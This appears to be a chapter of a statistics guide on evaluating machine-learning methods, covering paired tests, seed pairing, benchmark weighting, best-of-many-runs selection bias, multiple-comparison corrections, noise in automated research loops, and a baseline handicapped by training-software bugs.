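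Retraining on one fixed split lacks this benefit because the test examples never change. More than half of the most-used datasets on OpenML, a public repository, have fewer than 1,000 examples, so the random choice of test examples often has a large effect on the results.

Eve and colleagues also show that a more precise average does not come with a more precise error bar. The averages ranked the methods correctly far more often than significance tests within a single cross-validation detected real differences, and using more splits did not improve detection. The correction would predict this, because when a fifth of the data is held out, the corrected SE cannot fall below half of s, however many splits are used.

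In one of their experiments, they fine-tuned two language models, BERT and XLM-RoBERTa, to predict star ratings from 3,000 reviews. BERT was slightly better on average because a few XLM-RoBERTa runs failed badly. But a single split put XLM-RoBERTa ahead about three times in four, because it usually did better when it didn't fail. Averaging over 20 splits gave the right order in 56% of experiments, up from 24% for a single split, which is still only slightly better than chance for methods this close.

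### Two models on the same questions

In the running example, the two models answered 350 and 360 of 500 questions correctly. If their results were independent, the choice of questions would give the two-point gap a standard error of 2.9 points. Because both models answered the same questions, some of that uncertainty cancels out, by an amount that depends on how often the models disagree.

McNemar's test, a standard test for paired right-or-wrong results, uses only the questions on which the models disagree. It applies the coin-toss reasoning described earlier. If B alone is right on b questions and A alone on a questions, the statistic is

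(|b − a| − 1)² / (b + a)

and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. The scores fix b − a at 10 but not b + a. The table shows two ways in which the same 350 and 360 correct answers could have come about.

| | Disagreements split 50 to 40 | Disagreements split 15 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Both models right | 310 | 345 |
| Only B's model right | 50 | 15 |
| Only A's model right | 40 | 5 |
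| Both models wrong | 100 | 135 |
| Correlation between the results | 0.56 | 0.90 |
| SE of the gap | 1.9 points | 0.9 points |
| Statistic | 81/90 = 0.9 | 81/20 = 4.05 |
| p-value | 0.34 | 0.04 |

The gap is 2 points in both columns, but only the second is significant. At the extremes, the models could disagree on ten questions, with B's model right on all ten (p = 0.002), or on 290 (p = 0.6). A reader who knows only the scores of 70% and 72% cannot tell whether the gap is significant.

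Researchers therefore need to publish the result for each question. Chandrahas re-examined a table from the Llama 3 report that gives nine models' scores on MMLU, a test of 14,042 questions. Nobody had released the results question by question, so Chandrahas had to treat them as independent. Three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant after a correction for testing many pairs. One was between Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 89.9% and GPT-4o at 89.1%. If the two models' results are treated as independent, the gap has an SE of 0.37 points and is 2.2 SEs from zero. If the correlation between them was 0.5, the SE was 0.26 points and the gap was 3.1 SEs from zero.

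Pairing also reduces the number of questions that a test needs. Miller works through an example in which each model has a known probability of answering each question correctly. These probabilities are uniform between 0 and 1, and their correlation between the models is 0.5. Miller calculates that pairing reduces the variance of the difference by one third, from 1/6 to 1/9, but the formula 2 × variance × (1 − r) gives a reduction of one half, from 1/6 to 1/12. With this correction, the number of questions needed to detect a 3-point difference falls from Miller's estimate of 969 to about 730.

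McNemar's test assumes independent questions, so it needs an adjustment for benchmarks such as DROP, where several questions are about the same passage. Researchers can compute the difference between the models on each question, then use those differences to calculate a standard error clustered by passage.

A significant McNemar's test shows only that one trained model is better than another, because pairing the questions does not remove the luck in the two training runs. If a method's score varies across retraining runs with an SD of 1.5 points, the two runs add 4.5 to the variance of the gap between A and B. If the models' disagreements split 15 to 5, the questions add another 0.8, so the SE of the gap between the methods is √5.3 = 2.3 points. A two-point gap that is significant for the models is therefore less than one SE for the methods.

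### Pairing training runs by seed

Researchers can also pair the training runs themselves. Du (2025), in *When +1% Is Not Enough*, proposes training the baseline and the new method with the same seed, recording the difference, and repeating this with several seeds. Two calculations then have to agree before anyone claims an improvement:

1. A bootstrap confidence interval for the average difference, with an adjustment for bias and skew, must lie entirely above zero.
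2. A sign-flip test must give p below 0.05. If the methods are equally good, each difference could as easily have had the opposite sign, so the test reverses the signs at random and counts how often the average is at least as far from zero as the real one.

Du tried this with three seeds on two image datasets and one dataset of news headlines. CIFAR-10N contains the CIFAR-10 images with labels that include human errors. The changes to the baseline were small, such as label smoothing, which trains a model to give slightly less certain answers.

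| Data | Change to the baseline | Average gain | Bootstrap 95% interval | Sign-flip p | Unpaired t-test p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Label smoothing | 1.82 points | 0.37 to 2.62 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| CIFAR-10 | Smoothing and altered images | 0.93 points | 0.32 to 1.47 | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| CIFAR-10N | Label smoothing | 1.02 points | −1.26 to 2.25 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| CIFAR-10N | Smoothing and altered images | 0.93 points | 0.35 to 1.41 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
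| AG News | Label smoothing | 0.64 points | 0.46 to 0.79 | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| AG News | Smoothing and dropped words | 1.03 points | 0.76 to 1.20 | 0.24 | 0.003 |

With three seeds, the protocol could not have declared an improvement even for a 50-point gain, although Du presents the fact that it never declared one as a safeguard against exaggerated claims. Three differences have only 2³ = 8 patterns of signs, and the observed pattern and its mirror image always count toward p, so p cannot fall below 2/8 = 0.25. The values of 0.24 are slightly lower because the patterns were drawn at random. With five seeds the minimum is 2/32, or 0.06, so the protocol needs at least six, although Du suggests that five are enough to detect moderate gains.

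The bootstrap interval has the opposite fault of excluding zero too often. An average of resampled differences always lies between the lowest and highest of the three observed differences, so the interval excludes zero whenever all three have the same sign. When the two methods are equally good, this happens in one experiment out of four.

Du also compared a baseline with itself to look for false positives. Both copies used the same seeds, so every difference was zero, and these comparisons do not show how often any of the tests gives a significant result for equally good methods. Du's criticism of the unpaired t-test as too optimistic therefore lacks support. The test did give significant results for the two AG News changes, but those changes may well have helped.

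Pairing runs is still sound if the correlation between paired runs is high. Using the same seed does not guarantee this, because two methods that start from the same initial weights may soon diverge. Pairing works better when the two runs also share a new training set drawn for each pair. In the proportions used earlier, drawing new data accounted for half the variance of a score, so r could be as high as 0.5 if a poor sample harms both methods equally.

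If the paired scores are uncorrelated (r = 0), pairing makes the comparison slightly worse. A paired t-test on three differences needs a t-statistic above 4.30 for significance, compared with 2.78 for an unpaired test on six scores, because the paired test estimates the SD from fewer numbers. With six pairs, the sign-flip test gives a significant result only if all six differences have the same sign. For a true gain of 2 points and an SD of 1.5 points per method, the sign-flip test would detect the gain about one time in three if r is zero and a little over half the time if r is 0.5.

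### Averages over several benchmarks

Papers often summarize a comparison with a single average over several benchmarks. This is another weighted sum, and an ordinary average weights the benchmarks equally, which is itself a choice. Miller gives results for two invented models, Galleon and Dreadnought. Galleon leads by 2.5 points (SE 0.7) on MATH, which has 5,000 problems. It trails by 3.1 points (SE 2.1) on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming tasks, and by 2.7 points (SE 1.7) on MGSM. The table shows three ways to combine these numbers.

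| Weights | MATH | HumanEval | MGSM | Galleon's average lead | SE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | −1.1 points | 0.9 |
| By number of questions | 0.65 | 0.02 | 0.33 | 0.7 points | 0.7 |
| By precision (1/SE²) | 0.78 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 1.3 points | 0.6 |

Dreadnought wins with equal weights, and Galleon wins with either of the other two weightings. HumanEval has 2% of the questions but contributes 57% of the variance of the equal-weight average, because its variance is 2.1² = 4.4 out of a total of 7.8. Weighting by precision gives the smallest SE, but the result is mostly a MATH score. None of the three weightings is correct in general. If the three benchmarks stand for skills that matter equally, equal weights are right, and the way to reduce the noise is to use a larger programming test. Researchers should choose the weights before they see which ones favour their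 method.

The SEs in the table come from a diagonal S, which treats the benchmark scores as uncorrelated. That is reasonable for comparing two finished models, because the benchmarks have different questions, but not for comparing two training methods, because a lucky run can raise a model's scores on all the benchmarks at once. If each of ten benchmarks has an SD of 1.5 points between runs, and the correlation between benchmarks is 0.5, the average of one run's ten scores is less precise than the average of two independent scores.

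A comparison on real data can depend just as heavily on one benchmark. Williams compares how well a large language model and a graph neural network, which works on a sentence's grammatical structure, recognise natural sentences that mix two languages. The test covers 11 language pairs and 7,920 items. When the pairs are weighted equally, the language model leads by 2.2 points with an SE of 0.9, which looks significant. Its lead is 15.7 points on Turkish–English, which has only 216 items, and between −3.9 and 3.5 points on each of the other pairs. Without Turkish–English, the average lead falls to 0.8 points with an SE of 0.8. Weighting all 7,920 items equally gives a lead of 1.4 points with an SE of 0.7.

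These SEs apply to comparing the two models on these 11 language pairs. For predicting the result on a new pair, the SE should be based on the spread among the 11 leads, whose SD is 5.0 points. The SE of the equal-weight average is then 5.0 / √11 = 1.5 points, and the lead of 2.2 is no longer significant. Williams's own analysis, a Bayesian model that allows the lead to differ between pairs, gives a 74% probability that the two models would be practically equivalent on the next pair and a 21% probability that the language model would be better.

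## Reporting the best of many runs

The formula cᵀSc for the variance of a weighted sum assumes that researchers choose the weights before they see the scores. Researchers who train ten models and report only the best one give a weight of 1 to whichever score was highest and 0 to the other nine. Their reported score is too high on average, even if each of the ten scores is an unbiased measurement.

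### How far the best score exceeds the average

Let F(x) be the probability that one run scores below x. The best of n independent runs scores below x only if all of them do, which has probability F(x)ⁿ. For ten runs, this probability is one half when F(x) = 0.5^(1/10) ≈ 0.933. If scores are normally distributed, that x is about 1.5 standard deviations (SDs) above the method's mean. The best of ten runs therefore beats the mean by more than 1.5 SDs half the time, and by 1.54 SDs on average.

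The table applies this to a method identical to A, with an SD of 1.5 points between runs. The last column is n/(n + 1), because each of the n + 1 runs is equally likely to be the best.

| Runs tried | Average excess of the best run | In points | Chance that it beats a single run of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 SDs | 0 | 50% |
| 3 | 0.85 SDs | 1.3 | 75% |
| 5 | 1.16 SDs | 1.7 | 83% |
| 10 | 1.54 SDs | 2.3 | 91% |
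| 20 | 1.87 SDs | 2.8 | 95% |

The best of ten runs of A would score 2.3 points higher on average than a single run of A, which is more than the two-point gap between A and B. The standard deviation of the best score across sets of ten runs is only 0.59 times that of a single run, so another group that trains ten models and reports the best will probably get a similar score.

### Best seeds

Giles and Lawrence (1997), in *Presenting and Analyzing the Results of AI Experiments*, showed that trying many parameter settings on neural networks can make chance results look significant, which they called data snooping. They also found that the results of repeated trials often did not follow a bell curve, and advised researchers to describe their procedures precisely and show the whole distribution of results.

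Twenty years later, many researchers still trained several models, picked the best one on a validation set (data held back for such choices) and published its test score, often without saying how many they had trained. Bajgar, Kadlec and Kleindienst (2018), in *A Boo(n) for Evaluating Architecture Performance*, searched the 194 papers of a leading 2017 conference and found that only 11 mentioned any term related to hypothesis testing. They also trained one image classifier 74 times and one reading-comprehension model 370 times with fixed hyperparameters. The middle half of the scores spanned 0.98 points for the classifier and 1.20 for the reading model, about as large as the typical step from one published result to the next (0.86 and 1.15 points).

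Picking a run by its validation score raises the test score only as far as the two scores agree. If both follow a bell curve, the expected test score of the chosen run is

average test score + ρ × SD of the test scores × excess for n runs

where ρ is the correlation between validation and test scores, and the excess is the figure in SDs from the table. Bajgar and colleagues measured correlations of only 0.10 and 0.18 for their two models. Choosing the best of ten on the validation set would then raise the expected test score by less than 0.3 SDs.

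The correlation rose to 0.83 when they also drew the reading model's hyperparameters at random, because good settings help on both sets. The chosen model's expected score was then 61.3% for one run, 63.3% for five and 63.5% for twenty. The formula gives 63.4% for five runs but 64.6% for twenty, which is too high because the scores had a long lower tail and few lay far above the average.

For a claim about a training method, the simplest remedy is to report the mean of all the runs. But people who deploy a model often do train several and keep the best, and they want to know what that will give them. For this purpose Bajgar and colleagues proposed Boo(n), the expected best result out of n runs, estimated from a larger number of runs m. It sorts the m runs from worst to best on the validation set and gives the test score of run j the weight

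(j/m)ⁿ − ((j − 1)/m)ⁿ

The three Greek scores from earlier sections, 68.7, 76.2 and 76.4, can illustrate Boo(n) if the same scores are used for both ranking and reporting. With n = 2, the weights are 1/9, 3/9 and 5/9, which gives 75.5, compared with a mean of 73.8 and a maximum of 76.4. Unlike the maximum, Boo(n) doesn't grow just because a group does more runs, as long as everyone uses the same n and states it. Researchers should still report a confidence interval for it. The method does not fit a hyperparameter search in which each trial depends on earlier results, because the runs are not independent.

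### Checkpoints, variants and benchmarks

A training run usually saves several checkpoints, which are copies of the model at different stages. Suppose a run of method A saves ten equally good checkpoints, and each answers the 500 questions once. In Miller's uniform case, answer noise gives each score an SD of 1.8 points, so the best of the ten scores will be about 2.8 points too high on average. The excess is smaller if neighbouring checkpoints give similar answers. If the errors of every pair have correlation r, the excess is multiplied by √(1 − r).

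The same thing happens when researchers try ten versions of a method, score them all on the test set and report the best one. They have used the test set as a validation set.

Researchers sometimes do this openly. *Leveraging Model Soups to Classify Intangible Cultural Heritage Images*, a 2026 image-recognition study, tested 24 saved checkpoints with good validation scores and reported the one with the highest F1 score on the test set. The researchers did this because some checkpoints with high validation scores did up to 4 points worse on the test set. Selecting on a small validation set produces such drops, and choosing on the test set hides them. They also tested model soups, which average the weights of several checkpoints, but chose these on the validation set alone, so any comparison between the soups and the best single checkpoint is biased against the soups.

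The bias can be small. For a classifier of harmful prompts, *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) compares the checkpoint that did best on the test set with the one that did best on validation data. The two checkpoints' F1 scores differed by about 0.008 or less on five of six tasks and by 0.019 on the sixth.

Changing the rule for picking checkpoints can also change the gap between two methods. *Where the Numbers Come From* (2026) audits software that looks for intruders in computer logs and finds four systems that used test labels to choose a checkpoint, a threshold or a chain of models. It also compares a graph neural network with a simpler linear model, each trained ten times. The graph network had a large advantage when checkpoints were chosen by lowest validation loss, but the gap between their averages was much smaller at the final checkpoint. In six of the ten linear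 runs, the validation rule had picked the first checkpoint evaluated. Keeping the test set out of the choice is necessary, but it doesn't guarantee that the rule suits both methods.

The usual remedy is to choose a run or checkpoint on one set of questions and report its score on another. *PragReST* (2026), which trains models to understand implied meaning, picks the checkpoint with the highest accuracy on newly generated questions that share no items with its four test benchmarks. If there is only one set of questions, researchers can split it repeatedly. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) used the same 100 prompts for choosing and scoring. It also split them in half 200 times, each time choosing a checkpoint on one half and scoring it on the other. The checkpoint chosen most often was the reported one in six of seven settings. In the seventh, the paper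 reported a different checkpoint because its answers were broader, which is again a choice made after seeing results.

Choosing a checkpoint may not help. *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) finds that more validation data improved the choice for models trained on mathematics, but it could not establish that the chosen checkpoint was better than the last one. Always using the last checkpoint avoids the selection bias and takes no extra work.

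Retesting the best run on new questions removes luck in the test but not luck in training. Suppose again that a method is identical to A. Its underlying accuracy has a variance of 2.25 between runs, and answer noise on 500 questions adds 3.33, so the SD of a measured score is 2.4 points. The best of ten runs will measure 73.6% on average. About 40% of the excess over 70% (2.25 / 5.58) reflects a better model, so that model will score about 71.5% on new questions of the same difficulty. This is a correct estimate for the finished model, but the method still averages 70%, and only the mean over all ten runs estimates that average.

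Choosing which benchmark to report after seeing the results has the same effect as choosing the best run. If A and B are equally good on ten independent benchmarks, the probability that B has a significant lead on at least one is 1 − 0.975¹⁰, or 22%. In Williams's comparison of two models on 11 language pairs, reporting only Turkish–English would have shown a lead of 15.7 points instead of the average of 2.2.

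### Many tests at 5% each

Suppose researchers test 20 variants against the baseline, the tests are independent, and no variant has any effect. Each test has a 95% chance of correctly finding no effect, so the probability of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. With 20 tests and a 5% threshold, a result must have p below 0.0025. The chance of any false positive is then at most 20 × 0.0025 = 5%, even if the tests are not independent. They usually aren't, because variants tend to share a baseline, and an unlucky baseline makes all of them look good at once.

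Holm's procedure gives the same guarantee as Bonferroni and can detect more differences. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, stopping at the first failure. For five variants with p-values of 0.004, 0.011, 0.015, 0.03 and 0.20, the thresholds are 0.010, 0.0125, 0.0167, 0.025 and 0.05. The first three results are significant and the procedure stops at 0.03, whereas under Bonferroni only the first is significant.

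Suppose that m₀ of the variants have no effect. When the procedure reaches the first of these, it has accepted at most m − m₀ others, so the threshold is at most 0.05/m₀. The probability that any of the m₀ p-values is below 0.05/m₀ is at most 5%, so the procedure has at most a 5% chance of accepting a variant that has no effect.

Chandrahas applied Holm's procedure to all 36 pairs among the nine models in the MMLU table, because a ranking implies every comparison, not just those between neighbours. Three pairs failed only because of the correction. Their p-values were roughly 0.02 to 0.03, which would be significant in a single comparison. But the other 33 pairs had passed, so the smallest of the three p-values had to be below 0.05/3 = 0.017, and it narrowly missed.

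Correcting for multiple comparisons reduces statistical power. Detecting B's two-point advantage takes about nine runs per method with one test at the 5% threshold, but about 17 if B is one of 20 variants and the corrected threshold is 0.0025. Researchers can avoid most of the extra runs by picking one variant with a few runs that use little compute, then testing only that variant with new runs and new questions. This test needs no correction because it is a single test on new data.

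### Gains in a model that has not changed

Some statistics show an improvement even when nothing has improved, and researchers can measure how large this improvement is. Xu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B for three rounds with several methods that differ in which answers they train on:

- STaR keeps the model's own answers if they match the known solution.
- Majority-vote training keeps the answers that agree with the most common of eight attempts, so it needs no solutions.
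- Distillation, included for comparison, uses correct answers from a larger model.

An untrained copy of the model went through the same evaluation, so any gain or loss it showed had to come from the measurement.

When the untrained copy took the same test twice, as described earlier, 15 verdicts changed. Nine were losses and six were gains, or 1.5 losses per gain, although the model had not changed. With 128 answers per problem instead of one, and a rule that ignored small movements around a 50% success rate, the copy lost one problem and gained none.

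Another statistic, meant to detect new abilities, counts the problems that the trained model solves at least once after the original model failed all 128 attempts. By this measure, the untrained copy appeared to gain the ability to solve 7 of 25 competition problems (28%). If a model solves a problem once in 128 attempts on average, it has a 37% chance of failing all 128 and then a 63% chance of at least one success in the next 128, so 23% of such problems will count as new abilities. Selecting problems with a score of zero favors those on which the model was unlucky, so its score on them tends to rise when it is tested again.

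Requiring two correct answers brings the false rate in that comparison to zero, because all seven false gains had exactly one. But this threshold was based on only that comparison. Each trained model's starting point was another evaluation of the untrained model, so Xu and colleagues had eleven evaluations, and 110 ordered pairs, without running any more. Over those pairs, the false rate was 5.8% on average and 13.6% in the worst case. They calculated that an estimate from four evaluations could be anywhere from 2.2% to 9.8%, and that it took nine to get within 2 percentage points of the value from all eleven.

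They replaced the threshold with a test for each problem, comparing the trained model's 128 answers with all 1,408 from the untrained one. A false-discovery correction limited the expected share of detections that were false. To check the test, they treated each of the eleven untrained evaluations in turn as if it came from a trained model, and found no gains. Without the correction, the same check produced 13 false gains in 660 tests.

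On the 22 problems that the original model rarely or never solved, distillation produced a detectable gain on 8 to 11, depending on the seed. The methods that used the model's own answers did so on at most two of them. Training also caused some real losses on a larger set of 1,163 problems. STaR lost 106 that the model had solved before, and majority-vote training lost 88. The untrained copy typically lost eight when evaluated as many times as the trained models, and five when evaluated only twice.

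Whether majority-vote training raised or lowered accuracy depended on the training seed. The table shows the change in accuracy, in points, on the same 175 problems.

| Method | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Mean | SE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STaR | +5.6 | +5.6 | +6.9 | +6.0 | 0.4 |
| Majority vote | +4.0 | −2.8 | −1.0 | +0.1 | 2.0 |

Reporting only the best seed would give majority-vote training a gain of 4.0 points. Its scores have an SD of 3.5 points, so the best of three runs would average a gain of about 3.0 points even if the method had no effect. On the competition problems, the three runs changed the score by +3.3, −1.5 and +0.7 points. Seed 0, which many researchers would run first, gave the best result both times.

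Picking the best checkpoint could have been even more misleading. Xu and colleagues also used the majority vote as a reward for reinforcement learning on a separate set of problems, and tested the model on the competition problems. Its accuracy was about 18% before training, and 20.8%, 0.0% and 29.5% with the three seeds after one round. All three runs collapsed into endless repetition, the second in that first round and the others one or two rounds later. The best checkpoint of the best seed would have shown a gain of 11 points.

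### Research loops that keep every apparent improvement

AI agents now run many training experiments without supervision. In a typical loop, the agent changes the training code, runs it, and keeps the change if the score improves. *How Autoresearch will change Small Language Models adoption* describes one such loop, which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy ran on code for training a small language model. In two days it tried about 700 changes and kept about 20, which together cut the training time from 2.02 to 1.80 hours.

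A loop like this would keep some changes even if none had any effect. Suppose it runs each change once and keeps it if the score beats the best so far. The chance that run k is the best yet is 1/k, so the loop would keep about 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/701 ≈ 6 useless changes out of 700. Its final score would be about three SDs too good. Noise could account for a few of Karpathy's 20 improvements, but not all of them.

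How much this matters depends on the noise in the particular setup. *Who Moved the Frontier?* (2026) reports 26 five-minute runs of a version of the same code on a small desktop computer. The SD between seeds was 0.038 in bits per byte, which measures how well the model predicts text. Two of the changes tested improved the score by about three and nine times that SD, so a loop could recognise them easily. The paper also cites a study of 693 runs of unchanged code in a similar task, which estimates that a check with one seed would count about one useless change in seven as an improvement. After 20 useless changes, the chance of having accepted at least one would be 95%.

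*AutoScientists* (2026) describes a team of agents that measured the noise, then confirmed each improvement on several seeds. The seven changes they kept from roughly 75 experiments together improved the score by 0.017 bits per byte, 17 times that setup's noise of 0.001. On the desktop computer, the same gain would have been less than half an SD. The AI company Prime Intellect required agents to train each record attempt eight times on fixed seeds, and the average had to beat the target by a margin. Averaging reduces the noise in each attempt, but an agent that makes many attempts still benefits from selecting the best one.

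Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, measured how many of the changes that a loop keeps are real improvements. In each of 200 rounds, a language model proposed up to eight changes to a program that classifies forest types. The loop scored every change on the same 2,000 examples, and the researchers estimated its true effect on 50,000 others. They called a kept change false if its estimated true effect was zero or negative. The table shows results over 30 repetitions.

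| Rule for keeping a change | Kept per repetition | False ones in total | True final gain | Overstatement of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest apparent gain | 13.0 | 75 | 7.04 points | 0.43 points |
| Significant at 5% | 6.4 | 4 | 6.45 points | 0.31 points |
| Bonferroni for 1,600 comparisons | 1.3 | 0 | 2.35 points | 0.21 points |
| REUSE | 3.2 | 0 | 7.02 points | 0.05 points |

With the simplest rule, about one in five of the kept changes did not help, yet the final program was as good as any. A loop can therefore find a good model without giving reliable evidence about which changes work. The Bonferroni correction avoided keeping changes that did not help but missed most of those that did, although it reached 6.90 points when the loop had 10,000 examples.

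Ordinary corrections also assume that the candidates don't depend on the test data. In a loop they do, because the agent builds each change on those that scored well before. Sun and colleagues' method, REUSE, tells the agent only which change, if any, was kept, so later proposals can depend on the test data only through these decisions. REUSE divides the 5% error budget among the comparisons that could follow from every possible sequence of decisions. It gives early rounds a larger share, about 0.0016 for each comparison in the first round, compared with 0.00003 under Bonferroni. That probably explains why it found more real improvements, since the largest ones tend to come early.

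Very small test sets make the overstatement much worse. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) studied language models that rewrite their own instructions. These loops don't retrain the model, but they also keep whatever scores better. Checked against 600 questions the loop never used, its final score was 13 to 20 points too high when it chose on 16 questions and 1 to 5 points too high when it chose on 256. When a newer model started from instructions that were already good, loops with 16 questions showed a gain of 12.5 points on a question-sorting task, while true accuracy fell by 2.2 points.

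Most proposals in these loops were harmful, which increases the bias. Suppose a change truly lowers performance by 1.5 points and the measured difference has an SD of 1.5 points. The loop will accept the change 16% of the time, and when it does, the measured gain will average 0.8 points.

Hu and Tang also tried stricter rules, such as choosing a change on half of the questions and confirming it on the other half, but none reliably led to better final instructions. The reported gain was easier to fix. Scoring the first and last instructions on 64 unused questions removed its average bias and cut its typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7. The remaining error is as large as many of the gains, and they estimate that measuring a gain of a few points would take a few hundred unused questions.

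## Baselines that differ in more than the method

Testing on unused questions removes the luck of selection, and averaging over more training runs reduces random variation. Neither corrects for a badly set up baseline, because the same handicap lowers its score in every run. Statisticians call this constant error bias, unlike noise, which varies between runs.

### More runs of a handicapped baseline

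Suppose method A would average 73 points, but a software fault takes 3 points off every run, so it averages 70. Method B doesn't have the fault and averages 72. B is 1 point worse than A would be without the fault, but the experiment measures a lead of about 2 points for B. The table uses the SD of 1.5 points between runs, and its intervals are for a measured lead of exactly 2 points.

| Runs per method | SE of the lead | 95% interval | Chance that a t-test finds B significantly better |
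|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.2 points | −1.4 to 5.4 | 24% |
| 10 | 0.7 points | 0.6 to 3.4 | 80% |
| 100 | 0.2 points | 1.6 to 2.4 | over 99% |

The interval for three runs contains the true difference of −1, but the other two intervals do not. With more runs, the researchers are more likely to reach the wrong conclusion and more confident in it.

The average squared error of an estimate is bias² + SE². If a constant handicap to one method biases the estimated difference by 3, and SE² is 0.45 with ten runs per method, the average squared error is 9 + 0.45 = 9.45. With 100 runs per method it would still be 9.05. Researchers calculate the SE from the spread between runs, which a constant handicap does not change, so the error bar does not reflect the bias.

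### The design matrix

The fault in this example is in the software, and researchers cannot detect it from the experiment if A and B always ran on different software. They can check for this before training by listing what each run will use in a design matrix, which has one row per run and one column per factor. Suppose two runs of A use framework 1 (a framework is a package of ready-made training code) and two runs of B use framework 2.

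| Run | Score | Constant | Method B | Framework 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 71 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 71 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 73 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The last three columns are the design matrix. Each score is then modelled as

score = c + m × (method B) + s × (framework 2) + noise

where c is the average score of A in framework 1, m is the effect of switching to method B, and s is the effect of switching to framework 2. The method and framework columns are identical. The rank of a matrix is the number of columns that remain after removing every column that is a weighted sum of the others. This matrix has three columns but a rank of only two, so the data cannot determine three unknowns. They determine c = 70 and m + s = 2. The pairs m = 2, s = 0 and m = −1, s = 3 fit the scores equally well, and so does every other pair that adds up to 2. Statisticians say that the two effects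 are confounded.

The same conclusion follows from writing the estimate of m as a weighted sum of the four scores. The weights on the runs with method B must add up to 1 for the sum to contain m once, and the weights on the runs in framework 2 must add up to 0 for s to cancel. These are the same two runs, so no weights can meet both conditions, however many times the researchers repeat each run.

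Software that fits such models may return an answer anyway. Some programs drop one of the identical columns, which gives m = 2 and s = 0. Others pick the solution with the smallest coefficients, which gives m = 1 and s = 1. The data don't determine which answer is right, so computing the rank first is worthwhile.

The researchers can solve the problem by training A in framework 2, which adds the row (1, 0, 1) and raises the rank to three. Suppose this run scores 73. Comparing B with A inside framework 2 gives m = 72 − 73 = −1, and comparing A across the two frameworks gives s = 73 − 70 = 3. With only one run of A in framework 2, the SE of m is 1.5 × √(1/2 + 1) = 1.8 points, so the researchers need more of these runs. The runs of A in framework 1 contribute nothing to m, and training both methods in the same framework from the start would have avoided this waste.

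The model also assumes that framework 2 helps both methods equally. If it helps B more than A, the effects of method and framework interact, and the estimate of m holds only for framework 2. Measuring the interaction requires the fourth kind of run, B in framework 1.

Partial overlap is less serious, but it still makes the estimate of m less precise. Suppose that nine of ten runs of A use framework 1, nine of ten runs of B use framework 2, and the remaining run of each uses the other framework. The design matrix has rank three, but its method and framework columns have a correlation of 0.8, which multiplies the variance of m by 1 / (1 − 0.8²) = 2.8. The SE rises from 0.7 to 1.1 points.

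A design matrix shows only overlaps between recorded factors. When researchers copy a baseline's score from an older paper, the software, hardware, test prompt and tuning effort may all differ between the methods. Each difference, if recorded, would add a column identical to the method column.

### A faulty baseline behind several published gains

A common way to train a language model to reason is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate worked solutions, followed by reinforcement learning (RL). Several research groups have proposed mixed-policy methods, which combine imitation and reward in a single stage, and reported that these beat both SFT alone and SFT followed by RL.

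*SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (Limozin, Durech and colleagues, 2026) traced much of the reported advantage of mixed-policy methods to software. LUFFY's developers trained their early mixed-policy method in a framework called verl, but trained the SFT baseline in OpenRLHF, which uses the DeepSpeed library. The comparison therefore changed the framework along with the method, and the baseline's software contained two bugs.

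Both bugs concern gradient accumulation. Training software uses gradients to adjust a model's weights. A large batch of examples gives a more reliable gradient but may not fit in a graphics processor's memory, so the software splits the batch and adds up the gradients of the parts before it changes the weights. In Hugging Face's documentation page *Gradient accumulation*, for instance, four parts of 8 examples act as one batch of 32.

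The more damaging bug entered DeepSpeed in September 2024. It affected runs that kept the optimizer, which turns gradients into weight changes, in the computer's main memory. DeepSpeed copied only the gradient from the first part of each batch to main memory, so in Hugging Face's example, 24 of every 32 training examples would have had no influence on the model. The runs finished normally, so nobody had an obvious reason to suspect a fault.

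The other bug is an averaging mistake. The software should average the loss, or prediction error, over all tokens (words or pieces of words) in the worked solutions. Suppose a batch has two parts, one with 100 tokens and an average loss of 2, and the other with 900 tokens and an average loss of 1.

- The average over all tokens is (100 × 2 + 900 × 1) / 1,000 = 1.1.
- The average of the two averages is (2 + 1) / 2 = 1.5.

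The faulty software used the second calculation, which weights each token in the short part by 1/200 and each token in the long part by 1/1,800. A token in the short part therefore counts nine times as much. The error vanishes if all parts have the same number of tokens. Limozin and colleagues explain that parts of equal length are normal in pretraining, where the code came from, because the software there packs text that way. Worked solutions vary in length, so in fine-tuning the mistake affects almost every step.

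Unsloth's *Bugs in LLM Training* (2024), a software company's account of the same mistake, includes a proof that the faulty loss is always too high when there are two parts of two texts each. The proof works only because it assumes every text has the same total loss, whatever its length. If the long part in the example had the average loss of 2 and the short part 1, the correct value would be 1.9 and the faulty one would still be 1.5, which is too low.

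To separate the effects of the bugs, Limozin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a language model specialized in mathematics, by SFT in five configurations with three seeds each. The table gives the average over five mathematics tests and one general-knowledge test. The SEs are calculated from the published SDs.

| SFT configuration | Average score, mean ± SD | Gain over the faulty version (SE) |
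|---|---|---|
| OpenRLHF with both bugs | 48.3 ± 0.8 | |
| Averaging fixed | 49.1 ± 0.9 | 0.8 (0.7) |
| Optimizer fixed | 53.4 ± 0.4 | 5.1 (0.5) |
| Both fixed | 54.0 ± 0.2 | 5.7 (0.5) |
| verl | 53.8 ± 0.1 | 5.5 (0.5) |

The verl row restores the rank of the design matrix because it runs the baseline in the same framework as the newer methods. Once OpenRLHF is repaired, the 90% interval for the difference between the two independent implementations lies within half a point of zero. The faulty OpenRLHF version had a standard error of only 0.5 points over three runs, so its score was precise even though the fault handicapped the baseline.

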